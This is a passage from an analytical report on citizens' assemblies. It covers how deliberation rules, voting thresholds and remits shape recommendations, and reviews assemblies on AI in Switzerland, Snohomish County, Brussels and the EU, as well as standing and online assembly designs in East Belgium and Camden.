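Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only to other opponents, which is the reverse of polarization. Three weeks later, this group was even more favourable. The researchers concluded that the norms of deliberation can offset the effects of like-mindedness.

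The result is less impressive when compared with the control group, whose members never met but still drifted towards the middle on both sides. People who give an unusually strong answer once often give a milder one the next time, whether or not they have changed their minds. Opponents in like-minded groups moved only about 0.2 points more than opponents in the control group, and there were just five such groups. Supporters stayed where they were or moved away from the middle, while similar people in the control group moved half a point towards it, which looks like mild polarization. The clearest effect is among opponents in mixed groups, who moved about 1.3 points more than the control group.

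Even there, the two sides did not meet halfway, because opponents changed their views a good deal and supporters hardly changed theirs. Some opponents may have felt they were expected to give tolerant answers at a university, although the surveys were anonymous.

A second Finnish experiment put 187 Finnish speakers into like-minded groups to discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups with neither discussion rules nor a facilitator tended to polarize, while groups with both largely did not. The experiment could not separate the effect of the facilitator from that of the rules, but together they seem to restrain a move towards the extremes. Researchers who randomly assigned seats at public meetings elsewhere also found patterns of persuasion that did not fit Sunstein's theory.

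A facilitator can restrain polarization without steering members towards a compromise. Asking for objections that nobody has raised helps members judge a bold proposal, whereas repeatedly asking "what can we all live with?" will tend to produce the weakest version. Grönlund and Setälä warn that group pressure and undue influence by moderators are particular risks when members must produce a joint statement. Most assemblies differ from the experiments at this stage, so the experiments probably understate how much a facilitator can influence the final text.

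### Writing for the commissioner

Members who give up several weekends want their work to have an effect. The Leeds jurors, for example, asked for progress reports every three months for a year. A member who expects the commissioner to reject a bold proposal may prefer a modest one that is more likely to be accepted. The promise in Gdansk to carry out recommendations that win a supermajority strengthens this motive, because a proposal with 75% support may achieve nothing, while a more moderate version with 80% becomes policy.

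The closest thing to a test of whether politicians' presence makes participants more cautious comes from another Finnish process, a local assembly on transport in the centre of Turku. Half of the small groups contained only citizens, and each of the others also included two local councillors. According to Grönlund and Setälä, the councillors did not dominate, and participants' opinions changed in similar ways in both kinds of group. This is evidence against such an effect, but the study compared opinions, and people may keep a bold opinion while agreeing to a cautious proposal.

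Members may moderate their proposals less when they don't need the government's approval or don't expect to get it. President Macron's promise to pass on the climate convention's proposals "unfiltered" gave its members less reason to guess what the government would accept. An assembly that expects to be ignored may feel equally free to propose what it wants. Researchers could test this by telling some panels that the commissioning body will adopt whatever they pass and telling others that it will only consider their advice, provided both statements are true.

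### When assemblies recommend large changes

Ireland's constitution prohibited abortion in almost all circumstances. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 recommended changing it, and 64% of members who voted wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons. In the referendum of May 2018, about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the prohibition. The recommendation departed radically from existing law but was close to the centre of public opinion. If recommendations had required 80% support, the proposal for abortion without restriction as to reasons would have failed.

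The three assemblies on electoral reform illustrate the same point within a single subject. The two Canadian assemblies recommended replacing their systems, while the Dutch one recommended keeping a system that was already proportional. The Dutch members may have valued many of the same things as the Canadians and already had more of them, so their choice doesn't necessarily mean they were more timid.

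The French climate convention's remit made caution difficult. It had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice, and small measures alone would have missed that target. Its proposals included compulsory energy renovation of homes and lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. Even so, 62% of people in France supported the recommendations in a survey cited by Wells and colleagues. Climate assemblies in several other European countries have also recommended stricter regulation and more restraint in consumption than their governments' energy and climate plans contained.

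In these cases, existing policy was far from what people wanted once they had considered the question, and the remit allowed members to say so. The Irish and Canadian assemblies could propose changing a basic rule. The French assembly had a numerical target against which to judge its proposals. Oxford's members were also ambitious, but the council had limited how far they could go when it wrote the options.

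Bold recommendations do not always become policy. Ireland's earlier Constitutional Convention, which combined 66 citizens with 33 members of parliament, led to real policy changes. But Grönlund and Setälä report that it led to no such changes to the electoral system, where politicians had strong interests of their own. Someone who looked only at the resulting laws would think the convention was more moderate than it was.

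### Learning or dilution?

Some moderation is good judgement. A member may arrive wanting to ban a product, learn that hospitals depend on it, and settle for controls on its sale. Lindell describes the usual view that moderation is the desirable outcome because people with extreme opinions listen to other people's positions and find some merit in them.

But moderation does not prove that people have learned. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) studied individual participants in a Finnish experiment on immigration. They found no difference in social background or in cognitive and emotional profiles between those who moderated their views and those who moved towards the extremes. The moderates were not necessarily more thoughtful, since someone who learns that a problem is worse than they believed has a good reason to want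 stronger action.

In the 40-member example, readers cannot tell from the final report whether members learned something or the voting rule diluted the majority's view, because both could produce identical reports. If evidence about costs persuaded every member to lower their limit by two levels, a simple majority would pass level 3 instead of level 5. The assembly would also pass level 3 if it adopted an 80% rule and nobody's limit changed.

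Private questionnaires would distinguish these cases. If members' views change during the evidence sessions and the text matches their new views, learning is the better explanation. If their views stay the same but the text is weaker than those views, the drafting or voting weakened it. Asking again some weeks later would also help, since members who merely went along with the group should return to their earlier views. Across many assemblies, learning ought to make some recommendations bolder and others more cautious, while a consistent shift towards existing policy on every subject would suggest dilution.

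By these standards, there is evidence that participants' opinions reflected learning. Participants in deliberative polls changed their minds a good deal without moving toward the middle, and opponents of immigration in the Finnish experiment did not return to their earlier views. It is less clear what they learned, because the average share of correct answers to factual questions rose from 43% to 63%, but opponents who learned more facts did not change their opinions more than the others. Arguments may matter more than facts. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change to a selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, although the association depends on how argument quality is measured. According to the paper, standard measures of polarization can also miss complicated shifts of opinion, which is a reason for caution about the small averages in the deliberative polls.

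The evidence on written recommendations is weaker and less favourable. The Bürgerrat covered seven subjects in four days, with about an hour and a half for each. Observers found that members tended to make points one after another instead of answering each other, and that the small groups they studied in depth did not consider the full range of arguments before making recommendations. The near-unanimous votes that followed more likely reflect broad wording than agreement reached by working through trade-offs. One member of a European citizens' panel told Ballangé that people who lacked basic information were "just going to follow the majority".

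Even real learning doesn't guarantee sound judgement, particularly about rare harms, but a commissioner can at least find out what the members thought. Before they settle the text, members could vote by secret ballot on stronger and weaker versions of each important proposal, which would take perhaps an hour. A minister who knows only that level 3 passed with 80% of the vote may conclude that the public wants a small change, when the full count would show that 60% of members were ready to accept level 5.

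## Do assemblies understate serious harms, including those of AI?

A minister can use a full count of the votes to learn what members would accept. But if most members have underestimated a danger, their recommendation will be too weak even though the count is accurate.

A moderate recommendation is a serious mistake only if several conditions hold together. Doing too little about the harm must be far worse than doing too much. The members who expect the harm, or who would suffer it, must be a minority with a reasonable chance of being right. The assembly's procedure must also produce a recommendation that reflects only the majority's view.

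These conditions often don't hold. A council that is too timid about bus lanes can try again next year, and a minority with a good argument may persuade everyone else before the vote. The conditions are more likely to hold for rare catastrophes, which nobody can learn about by trial and error, and for harms that fall on a small group.

### Forty estimates of a catastrophe

Suppose 40 members have heard the evidence on a technology that could cause a catastrophe in the next ten years. Thirty of them put the chance at 0.1% and ten put it at 20%. A commissioner who wants a single figure can combine these estimates in several ways, and the highest result is about 50 times the lowest.

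| Method | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 0.1% | Some members may be careless or exaggerating |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 0.4% | Members saw similar evidence, and their errors are multiples, as often too high as too low |
| Mean (the ordinary average) | About 5.1% | Each member is equally likely to have the right figure |

The median does not depend on how high the ten large estimates are, and would still be 0.1% if all ten members had said 99%. This protects the result from people who exaggerate to get their way, but it also leaves out the ten members' warning.

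Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The geometric mean multiplies all the members' odds together and takes the 40th root:

*(0.001/0.999)^(30/40) × (0.20/0.80)^(10/40) ≈ 0.004*

That is a probability of about 0.4%. For small risks, this method treats the gap between 0.01% and 0.1% as about the same as the gap between 0.1% and 1%, which suits a question on which people disagree by factors of ten or more. But if even one member answers "zero", the result for the whole group is zero.

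The mean is correct if there is a one in four chance that the worried members have the right figure, because a 25% chance of a 20% risk and a 75% chance of a 0.1% risk add up to 5.1%. But a quarter of the seats is not much of a reason to give them a quarter of the weight. If they are simply mistaken, the mean overstates the risk 50 times over. With *w* as the chance that they are right,

*risk = 0.1% + w × 19.9%*

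If *w* is 5%, the risk is about 1.1%, which is 11 times the median. So the risk can be well above what most of the assembly thinks, even if the worried members are probably wrong.

Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing £500 billion, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 0.2%. If members vote according to their own estimates, they reject it by 30 votes to 10. By the formula, however, it is worth buying if there is more than about a 0.5% chance that the ten worried members are right.

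If the 30 members in the majority listened carefully to the other ten and still settled on 0.1%, they can reply that their estimates already allow for the chance that they are wrong, and that a further allowance would count that chance twice. The calculation is more worrying if they never heard the ten members' reasons or never thought about what the disagreement implied.

Giving weight to every alarming estimate is also risky. In most groups of 40, somebody will fear phone masts or something else that the evidence suggests is harmless. If a small *w* and an enormous imagined loss were enough to justify a precaution, a commissioner would have to pay for one against every such fear. The size of *w* therefore has to depend on how good the minority's reasons are and what its members know about the subject.

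Some people who know AI systems well give high estimates of the risk. The Common Dreams opinion article *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. But people who fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and nobody has a record of successful predictions about human extinction. These estimates are enough to rule out treating *w* as zero, but they don't justify treating the figures as the truth.

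### Harms that fall on a few people

A harm can also be certain and still go unnoticed if it falls on few people. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that a random assembly of 40 includes none of its members is

*0.95^40 ≈ 0.13*

| Members | Chance that the group has no seat | Average number of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 36% | 1 |
| 40 | 13% | 2 |
| 150 | Under 0.1% | 7.5 |

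In an assembly of 40, the group has two seats or fewer in about two draws out of three. In those assemblies, if members talk at five tables of eight, at least three tables have nobody from the group. Stratification is unlikely to help, because organisers seldom ask whether someone depends on medical equipment at home or speaks with an accent that voice software misunderstands.

If a harm affects only two of an assembly's 40 members, those two hold 5% of the votes and depend on the others to care about it. The others often do, because people who give up their weekends to advise on public policy don't usually vote only for themselves. But the others have to know about the harm first, and the two members may not want to explain their own misfortunes to strangers.

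### Four assemblies on AI

The harms that members discuss also depend on the questions organisers ask and the witnesses they invite. Four recent processes that dealt with AI differ a good deal in both.

| | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Snohomish County, US, 2026 | European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | Brussels jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Concerns and proposals about AI in general | How the county should use AI in its services | Democratic resilience, with AI as one topic | Conditions for an imagined AI system that rations electricity |
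| Members | 40 | 40 selected, 29 reported as meeting | About 150 | 20 selected, 9 at the last session |
| Length | 4 days | 3 weekends | 3 sessions over three months | 3 days |
| Rule for passing | Votes where members disagreed | 80% | Vote by the whole panel | Consensus |
| Strongest recommendation on AI | Limit AI systems' power to decide on their own | Humans always make the final decision | Manage the risks of new technologies | No power cut without checking the situation |
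| Rejected or left out | One of eight groups of issues | A limit on replacing staff with AI (79%) | None reported | Whether to use AI at all |

The Swiss assembly had the most open remit. The EPFL AI Center wanted to hear members' concerns and turn them into proposals, so members were free to discuss losing control of AI. In the centre's survey of people in the region before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer were that concerned about job losses. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of the answers, almost the same as ethics and transparency.

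Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals deals directly with keeping control of advanced AI. The proposals include a federal AI office, a label for human creations, an independent body to audit ethical practice and a task force on cybercrime. Members express their fear of losing control in the preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". They call for limits on the ability of AI systems to make decisions autonomously, warn that AI may be developing too fast for politics, and ask the authorities to act without delay. The preamble is bolder than most of the proposals, but it is only a summary of members' closing remarks and doesn't specify who should impose the limits or how.

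After the first weekend the members had eight groups of issues, which they cut to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. The centre's report does not name the dropped theme or give any vote counts. On average, members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start, as the Belgian panel's members did in 2024. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated. They had also spent four days as guests of a university centre that works on AI, although they rated its neutrality highly.

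The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had a narrower question. The National Civic League, the organisation behind the project, says in *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* that the task was to guide the county council's approach to AI in county services. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the assembly's 40 members approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. But *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by KNKX, a local radio station whose earlier reporting helped prompt the assembly, says that 29 people met.

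At least one recommendation, that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed because of the 80% threshold. It received 79%, which is 23 votes if all 29 members took part, in which case one more vote would have passed it. Losing a job is a concentrated harm, and the county employees who might lose theirs did not give evidence. The county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, although a councillor who sponsored the project had recommended sending some.

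The members still passed some strong measures. They wanted humans to make all final decisions, residents to have legal recourse if the county leaked their data, and a board of experts, residents and employees to oversee the county's use of AI. The final report also included recommendations with 50% to 80% support, marked "broad support".

One small group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and some members preferred a limit of 5%. Either limit could miss serious harm concentrated among a few residents. A system that is wrong 60% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of residents, and 2% of the time for everyone else, has an overall error rate of 4.9%, so it would pass under both limits.

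Members seem to have noticed this problem themselves. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with the help of AI, quotes one of the witnesses, the technology executive Al Hleileh. He recalls that members asked whether systems could be wrong in specific cases and not just in the aggregate, and who would be accountable when an algorithm influenced a decision about a permit or a benefit. He had not usually heard such questions from people who buy technology for governments.

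Other harms fell outside the remit. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators brought the discussion back to the set topic whenever someone raised the environmental effects of data centres. The organiser replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others then wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators eventually agreed to include them in a separate appendix.

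Another member, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "basically just stop everything", but came to understand that this was "completely not an option". She also grew to appreciate uses such as translation, so she may have partly changed her mind about AI itself. Members could propose restrictions on particular uses, and some discussed stopping employees from using AI for emails. But the county was already using AI for tasks such as assisting the people who answer emergency calls, and people who oppose AI outright have little to vote for in an assembly on how to use it.

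### A jury that could not question the technology

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that the two researchers helped to design as part of a project on energy. Jurors considered an AI system, not yet built, that would decide which households got electricity during a shortage. The researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this at all, because the project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

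Concentrated harm mattered a great deal here, since a power cut that annoys most households could kill someone who relies on a ventilator. Yet of the 20 selected jurors, 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third. Nine people chosen at random would, more often than not, include nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Members of local energy-sharing schemes could also have given evidence, but the researchers left them out for practical reasons and because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

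The jurors produced seven guiding principles, including that the system should meet everyone's primary needs, favour the disadvantaged, collect as little data as possible and allow users to object. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that these look much like the abstract lists that companies and expert committees write, which the jury was supposed to improve on. They conclude that such juries could change how AI is developed, but that theirs risked merely affirming it.

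The jurors came close to the excluded question. An exercise in which they had to choose which of two imaginary households would keep its power became emotional, and the researchers inferred that jurors implicitly thought some dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve. A jury with a wider remit could have turned that view into a recommendation. But nobody had designed the system yet, so the researchers couldn't tell jurors how it would work or what data it would use, which would have made a firm recommendation hard to write under any remit.

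### Panels on European policy

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience covered much more than AI. The Brussels Times reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, after discussing subjects including political transparency, social media, inequality and preparation for crises. Hardly anybody could disagree with the panel's position on technology, which was that people should benefit from new technologies while the risks are properly managed, according to Calea Europeană's Romanian news report *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*.

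The panel was bold on at least one subject. According to the headline of Portfolio's Hungarian report *Brüsszel a demokrácia védelméről kérdezett, az európaiak az üres lakásokat is megadóztatnák* (2026), members would also tax empty homes. They had three sessions for many subjects, which left little time to study any one danger of AI, so a general statement about managing risks would be expected whether or not they were worried.

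Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are harsher about two earlier panels, which they watched in person. In 2023 the Commission asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". The question presupposed that someone should develop them. Only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. The experts included an executive from the carmaker Renault, and the organisers showed members his company's promotional video with no critical reply.

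The 2024 Belgian panel on AI had a similar limit. Contesting the development of AI was outside its scope, and its organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. Petit and Oleart observed that the experts were mostly positive about AI, with the notable exception of deepfakes, which are fake but realistic images, sound or video. In the report of the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, the heading of the panel's message on deepfakes calls them a "serious risk for people and democracy".

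What the experts told members may partly explain their worries, but deepfakes were also a familiar problem by 2024, and 77% of respondents to the Swiss survey were very concerned about telling real information from fake. Petit and Oleart argue that both panels served to build support for existing EU policy. However, they had no comparable panel with a wider remit, and members who already liked EU policy could have written much the same reports.

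### Has anyone asked an assembly about catastrophe?

None of these processes asked members how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or whether companies should halt its development. No well-known assembly seems to have been convened to answer either question, although a smaller one may have been.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Because this is a proposal, it provides no evidence of what such an assembly would recommend.

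The closest evidence comes from climate change, another subject with severe and long-lasting harms. The French convention, whose remit included a demanding target, recommended large changes, which suggests that ordinary people in an assembly can take a serious harm seriously. But its members didn't have to decide how dangerous climate change was, because the target was already based on an answer to that question. An assembly on catastrophic risk from AI would hear experts disagree about the danger itself, so it would be much more like the example of the 40 estimates.

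### What opinion polls add

Polls have asked people more directly about the speed of AI. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered US voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

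The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports figures that sound more dramatic. Americans preferred human control to speed of development by eight to one, and 72% of voters thought companies should be legally responsible for harms from AI. The article presents these figures alongside a campaign declaration that demands a pause in the race to build superintelligence. Few people would choose speed over human control if asked to pick one, so we can learn little from the ratio about how much speed they would give up, or for how much control.

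A poll and an assembly can differ without either being wrong, because a poll measures what people think without preparation, while an assembly answers only the question its organisers set. For example, half of American voters can think AI is moving too fast while an assembly in Snohomish County recommends disclosure rules for emails, since nobody asked that assembly about the speed of AI.

Polls are better than assemblies at measuring the opinions of small groups within a population. A simple random sample of 1,502 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and it would include about 75 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The margin for those 75 is about 11 points, which is wide but still useful. An assembly of 40 would include about two people from the group, too few to estimate its opinion. A commissioner could therefore use a poll to find out who expects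 to suffer a harm before choosing the assembly's witnesses.

The Swiss centre could have checked whether its members came to take the danger of uncontrollable AI more or less seriously, because its first survey had a suitable question. Its final report gives the change in members' overall view of AI, but no separate figure for their concern about uncontrollable systems. Someone can become more positive about AI overall, for example because of its medical uses, while also becoming more afraid of losing control of it.

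### Did members think the risk was small, or did nobody ask?

An assembly may recommend nothing about a harm because its members thought it was minor, because they thought it was serious but beyond the commissioner's power, or because they never had a chance to consider it. Readers may assume the first reason, but they can usually tell which one applies from the remit, the list of witnesses and the votes.

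In Brussels, the organisers prevented jurors from discussing whether to use AI, so the jury's silence on the matter is not evidence of what jurors believed. In Snohomish County, the question excluded a global catastrophe and, for the most part, the environment. It did cover the danger to jobs, which about four-fifths of members wanted to limit, but that support fell short of the required threshold. The published summaries of the European panel are too general to support a conclusion either way.

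The Swiss assembly is the hardest to interpret. Members could have proposed measures against uncontrollable AI, and the preamble suggests they cared about it. They may have dropped the subject because they thought Switzerland could do little about systems built abroad, or because a label for human art is much easier to draft than a limit on machine autonomy. They may also have decided other problems mattered more. A published record of the vote that cut eight groups of issues to five would have helped settle this.

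So there is little evidence that members of these assemblies considered a grave danger from AI and wrongly dismissed it. There is much stronger evidence that organisers kept such questions off the agenda. The remit limited the Brussels jurors, whereas the voting rule blocked the Snohomish recommendation on jobs, so fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. A government or company therefore should not cite an assembly's silence as a sign that the public considers AI safe.

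### Hearing from the people at risk

Organisers can make up for a missing group by inviting someone from it to give evidence. This reduces the chance that nobody speaks for the group from 13% to almost zero, and one more witness costs very little. For example, the English juries on AI heard from a patient waiting for a kidney. In Snohomish County, employees could have described their work for an hour without taking part in the decision, which would hardly have threatened the assembly's independence.

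A catastrophe would affect everyone, so there is no particular group to invite. Members should instead hear from at least one expert who thinks the risk is high and one who thinks it is tiny, and watch them question each other. Written summaries are a poor substitute because members need to see which objections each expert can answer.

Trying not to understate harms may lead an assembly to overstate them. A moving story can make a rare harm seem common, and people who would benefit from a technology may be harder to identify than those it has hurt. Organisers can limit this by giving members the best available figures for how often the harm happens and by calling witnesses who would be worse off under a precaution.

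### Asking about severity separately

A vote on a policy combines several judgements. A member may vote against a ban because she thinks the danger is small, because she thinks the ban would not work, or because she does not believe the council would adopt it. If the assembly records only the vote, nobody can tell which of these reasons she had.

Before they vote on policies, members could therefore say in private how likely they think a harm is, how bad it would be and for whom, and how sure they are. Collecting the answers would take perhaps 20 minutes. Most people find very small probabilities hard to judge, and an answer of "1%" may just mean "unlikely", so the questionnaire should offer comparisons with familiar risks. The mock juries in Phoenix were more consistent when they used a bounded scale than when they set sums of money, which suggests that fixed options would also work better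 here than a blank space.

Even so, nobody should treat the answers as a forecast. Forty people who have spent a few days on a subject can't reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and averaging their guesses won't fix that. They are much better placed to judge how much risk the public should have to bear.

Organisers can use this by asking members what the policy should be under different assumptions. They could ask the 40 members in the example what to do if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, and then if it were 20%. Perhaps nearly all would continue development under the first assumption and halt it under the second. The members would then agree about values and disagree only about the size of the risk, and the commissioner would know that better evidence on it was worth paying for. If they still disagreed when everyone assumed the same risk, more evidence would probably not settle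 the matter.

### Publishing what the minority thinks

The simplest reform after the vote is to publish every proposal that reached a vote, with the number for and against. This would add a few pages to a report. The Snohomish report went further than many by including recommendations with more than 50% support, but that threshold would still exclude a concern shared by ten of 40 members (25%) or by two (5%). For numerical estimates, the commissioner should see all 40 figures, because an average would hide a split between two camps.

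In a small assembly, a breakdown of votes by age, origin or occupation could reveal how one member voted, so organisers should publish only the totals.

A minority report gives the reasons for a disagreement, which numbers alone do not. The environmental appendix in Snohomish County is close to being one. The members who wrote it had to do so in their own time and negotiate for its inclusion, which less determined members might not have done. It would be fairer to announce at the start that dissenting members may add a page or two of reasons, and to give them a facilitator and time to write. A minimum of two signatures would be better than ten, because ten would serve the members who feared a catastrophe but exclude the two who belonged to a small affected group.

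Minority reports have drawbacks. A commissioner who dislikes the main recommendations can quote the dissenters instead, and members may try less hard to agree if they know they can write their own text. A dozen separate appendices would also bury the warnings that deserve attention. Limits on length would help, as would requiring dissenters to state in each report what evidence would change their minds.

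The commissioner should have to answer these reports in its public reply, just as it answers the recommendations. It could still reject a warning from ten members out of 40, but it would have to explain why it thought they were wrong, and experts who disagreed could challenge that explanation.

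## Can assemblies be made faster and cheaper without losing what makes them legitimate?

Parallel panels, extra witnesses and minority reports would improve an assembly, but most of them would also make it slower or more expensive. Organisers who want to save time or money can instead keep a permanent assembly, meet online, use AI to draft the recommendations, or have AI agents deliberate in place of people.

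The time each option saves depends on which stage it shortens. Members typically meet for about four days in a process of five to six months, so software that halved the discussion would save about two days. A commissioner with a permanent staff and settled rules could save weeks or months of preparation.

### Keeping an assembly in place

The German-speaking region of Belgium, which has about 77,000 inhabitants, has had a standing system of citizens' panels since 2019. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former participants, chooses each topic and sets the panel's size and reporting date. A permanent secretary employed by the regional parliament then convenes a new panel, invites experts and hires a moderator. Parliament must debate the recommendations twice within a year of the panel's report.

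This removes the stage in which organisers persuade a public authority to commit itself, which takes at least two months for an ordinary assembly. But somebody has to do that work once, to set up the system. Niessen and Reuchamps (2020), who helped to design it, describe its origins in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. The region's parties discussed a permanent body in January 2018, 14 experts drew up a model that July, and parliament passed the law in February 2019. The system began operating in September 2019, 20 months after the first discussion.

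Recruitment still starts afresh for every topic. In *Bürgerdialog*, a press release of 24 April 2025, the Parliament of the German-speaking Community announced that it had drawn about 2,000 names for the seventh panel, on how to make life in old age attractive. Its committee agendas list the presentation of the panel's recommendations on 17 December, nearly eight months later, even though the Council had already chosen the topic. A standing system is therefore not automatically faster than a well-run single assembly, although this panel might have reported sooner if its question had been urgent.

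The replies took even longer. The sixth panel's recommendations on teaching emotional skills in schools reached parliament on 19 November 2024, and the final plenary vote came 16 months later, on 30 March 2026, according to *Ausschuss II*, a record of committee business from the Parliament of the German-speaking Community. The fifth panel had a similar wait. Parliament gave its opinion on that panel's recommendations in November 2023 and held the plenary debate on what the authorities had done about them in March 2025, according to Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration*. An election and a change of government came in between, which may explain some of the delay.

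Follow-up also limits how many panels the region can hold. The original plan was one to three a year. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the researchers who follow the project, reports that staff and Council members could not keep up with recommendations from several panels at once. Parliament amended the law to provide for five panels per legislative term, or about one a year. Convening panels faster would have achieved little if officials were still working through the previous report.

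The system has advantages besides speed. Ordinary citizens control most of the agenda, which few assemblies allow. Council members also meet ministers and sit in on committees to follow what happens to recommendations. They can also return to a subject. In 2022 a panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

Parliament has since taken back some of this control. Under the amended law, at least one topic must come from the body in which the parties set parliament's own agenda. This makes politicians more likely to want the advice, but Velghe and colleagues warn that parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching. A standing assembly can also fall into disuse. Missions Publiques' *Belgium*, a discussion of similar bodies in the country, includes a warning that a new majority may find a permanent mechanism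 hard to abolish but can decline to use it. The East Belgian law prevents this by making the panels compulsory.

Brussels's permanent climate assembly made a more modest saving by cutting its membership from 100 to 70 for the second cycle. It spent the money on a more diverse membership and better sessions. In the cost model based on Involve's local budget, that cut would save about 20%, which would pay for a good deal of door-to-door recruitment.

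A commissioner could also save the weeks spent on recruitment by keeping the same members for several questions. But one unlucky draw would then affect every answer, and companies would know whom to lobby. It would be safer to recruit a large reserve once a year and draw a new panel from it for each question. This might also reduce self-selection by people fascinated by AI, because members would join the reserve before they knew the subject. Some would still withdraw when they heard the question.

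### A standing assembly on AI for the UK

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* announces a 2026 report recommending that the UK government set up a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Many of them attended because of their work, so their support is not evidence that a representative group of citizens would want such an assembly. The university also cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. This suggests that people want more influence, though not necessarily through an assembly.

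An assembly devoted to AI could save more preparation time than East Belgium's panels, which move from nursing care to schools to housing. Its staff could keep a list of witnesses and update one basic briefing instead of writing a new one for each panel. But any slant in the briefing would carry over from one panel to the next, so the staff would need outside critics to review it regularly, including people who think AI is more dangerous than the staff do and people who think it is less dangerous.

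### Meeting online in Camden

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the London borough of Camden became the first place to try Waves, a method that alternates between short contributions from many people and longer discussion among a few. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an article by Demos, the think tank that leads the project, describes Waves as a €1 million trial covering two councils. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports on the local process, which was about care for adults who are ill, disabled or old.

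| Phase | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| September–October | Over 1,200 residents | Wrote what would matter most to them in care, in about 11 minutes |
| November–December | 41 panel members | Heard experts, discussed priorities and suggested actions in three sessions |
| January–February | Over 550 residents | Read a summary and suggested what the panel should consider, in about 10 minutes |
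| February–March | 30 returning panel members | Drafted and voted on "expectations" over 12 hours |

The council's conclusion that deliberation can be scaled to more than a thousand residents is too generous, because nearly all of them only answered a survey. The 1,200 people in the first phase spent 11 minutes each, or about 220 hours in total, whereas the 30 people in the last phase spent a total of 360 hours. The survey did give the panel a wide range of concerns to start from, and 59% of those who answered had never taken part in a council decision. Letting the public comment halfway through also partly addresses Lafont's objection that outsiders never hear an assembly's reasons.

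The process took five and a half months from launch to final vote, which was no quicker than an ordinary assembly. The surveys and the gaps around them used up any time the organisers saved by not booking halls.

It is hard to tell whether Camden's process was cheaper. Its delivery budget was £31,500, less than half the minimum in Involve's budget for a local assembly, but this excluded reporting, evaluation, and the time of the Camden and Demos staff who designed the process and led the discussions. Without design, facilitation and reporting, Involve's in-person assembly would cost between £28,000 and £46,500. Camden's budget was therefore about the same, though it reached many more people.

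Some of the planned savings failed. The council used a platform called PSi, on which people talk in small audio groups and vote on ideas, because it was supposed to need fewer facilitators. Staff still had to step in, and members found it harder to use than Zoom. Members had to rank 71 ideas in ten-minute rounds, so nobody could consider them all properly. The council judged the exercise premature and the platform "not fit for our purpose". Hardly anyone used an AI tool that answered questions using a library of trusted documents. The council also decided not to use the survey platform's AI predictions of how residents would vote, because of unresolved technical questions. By the last phase, the panel was meeting on ordinary video calls with human facilitators.

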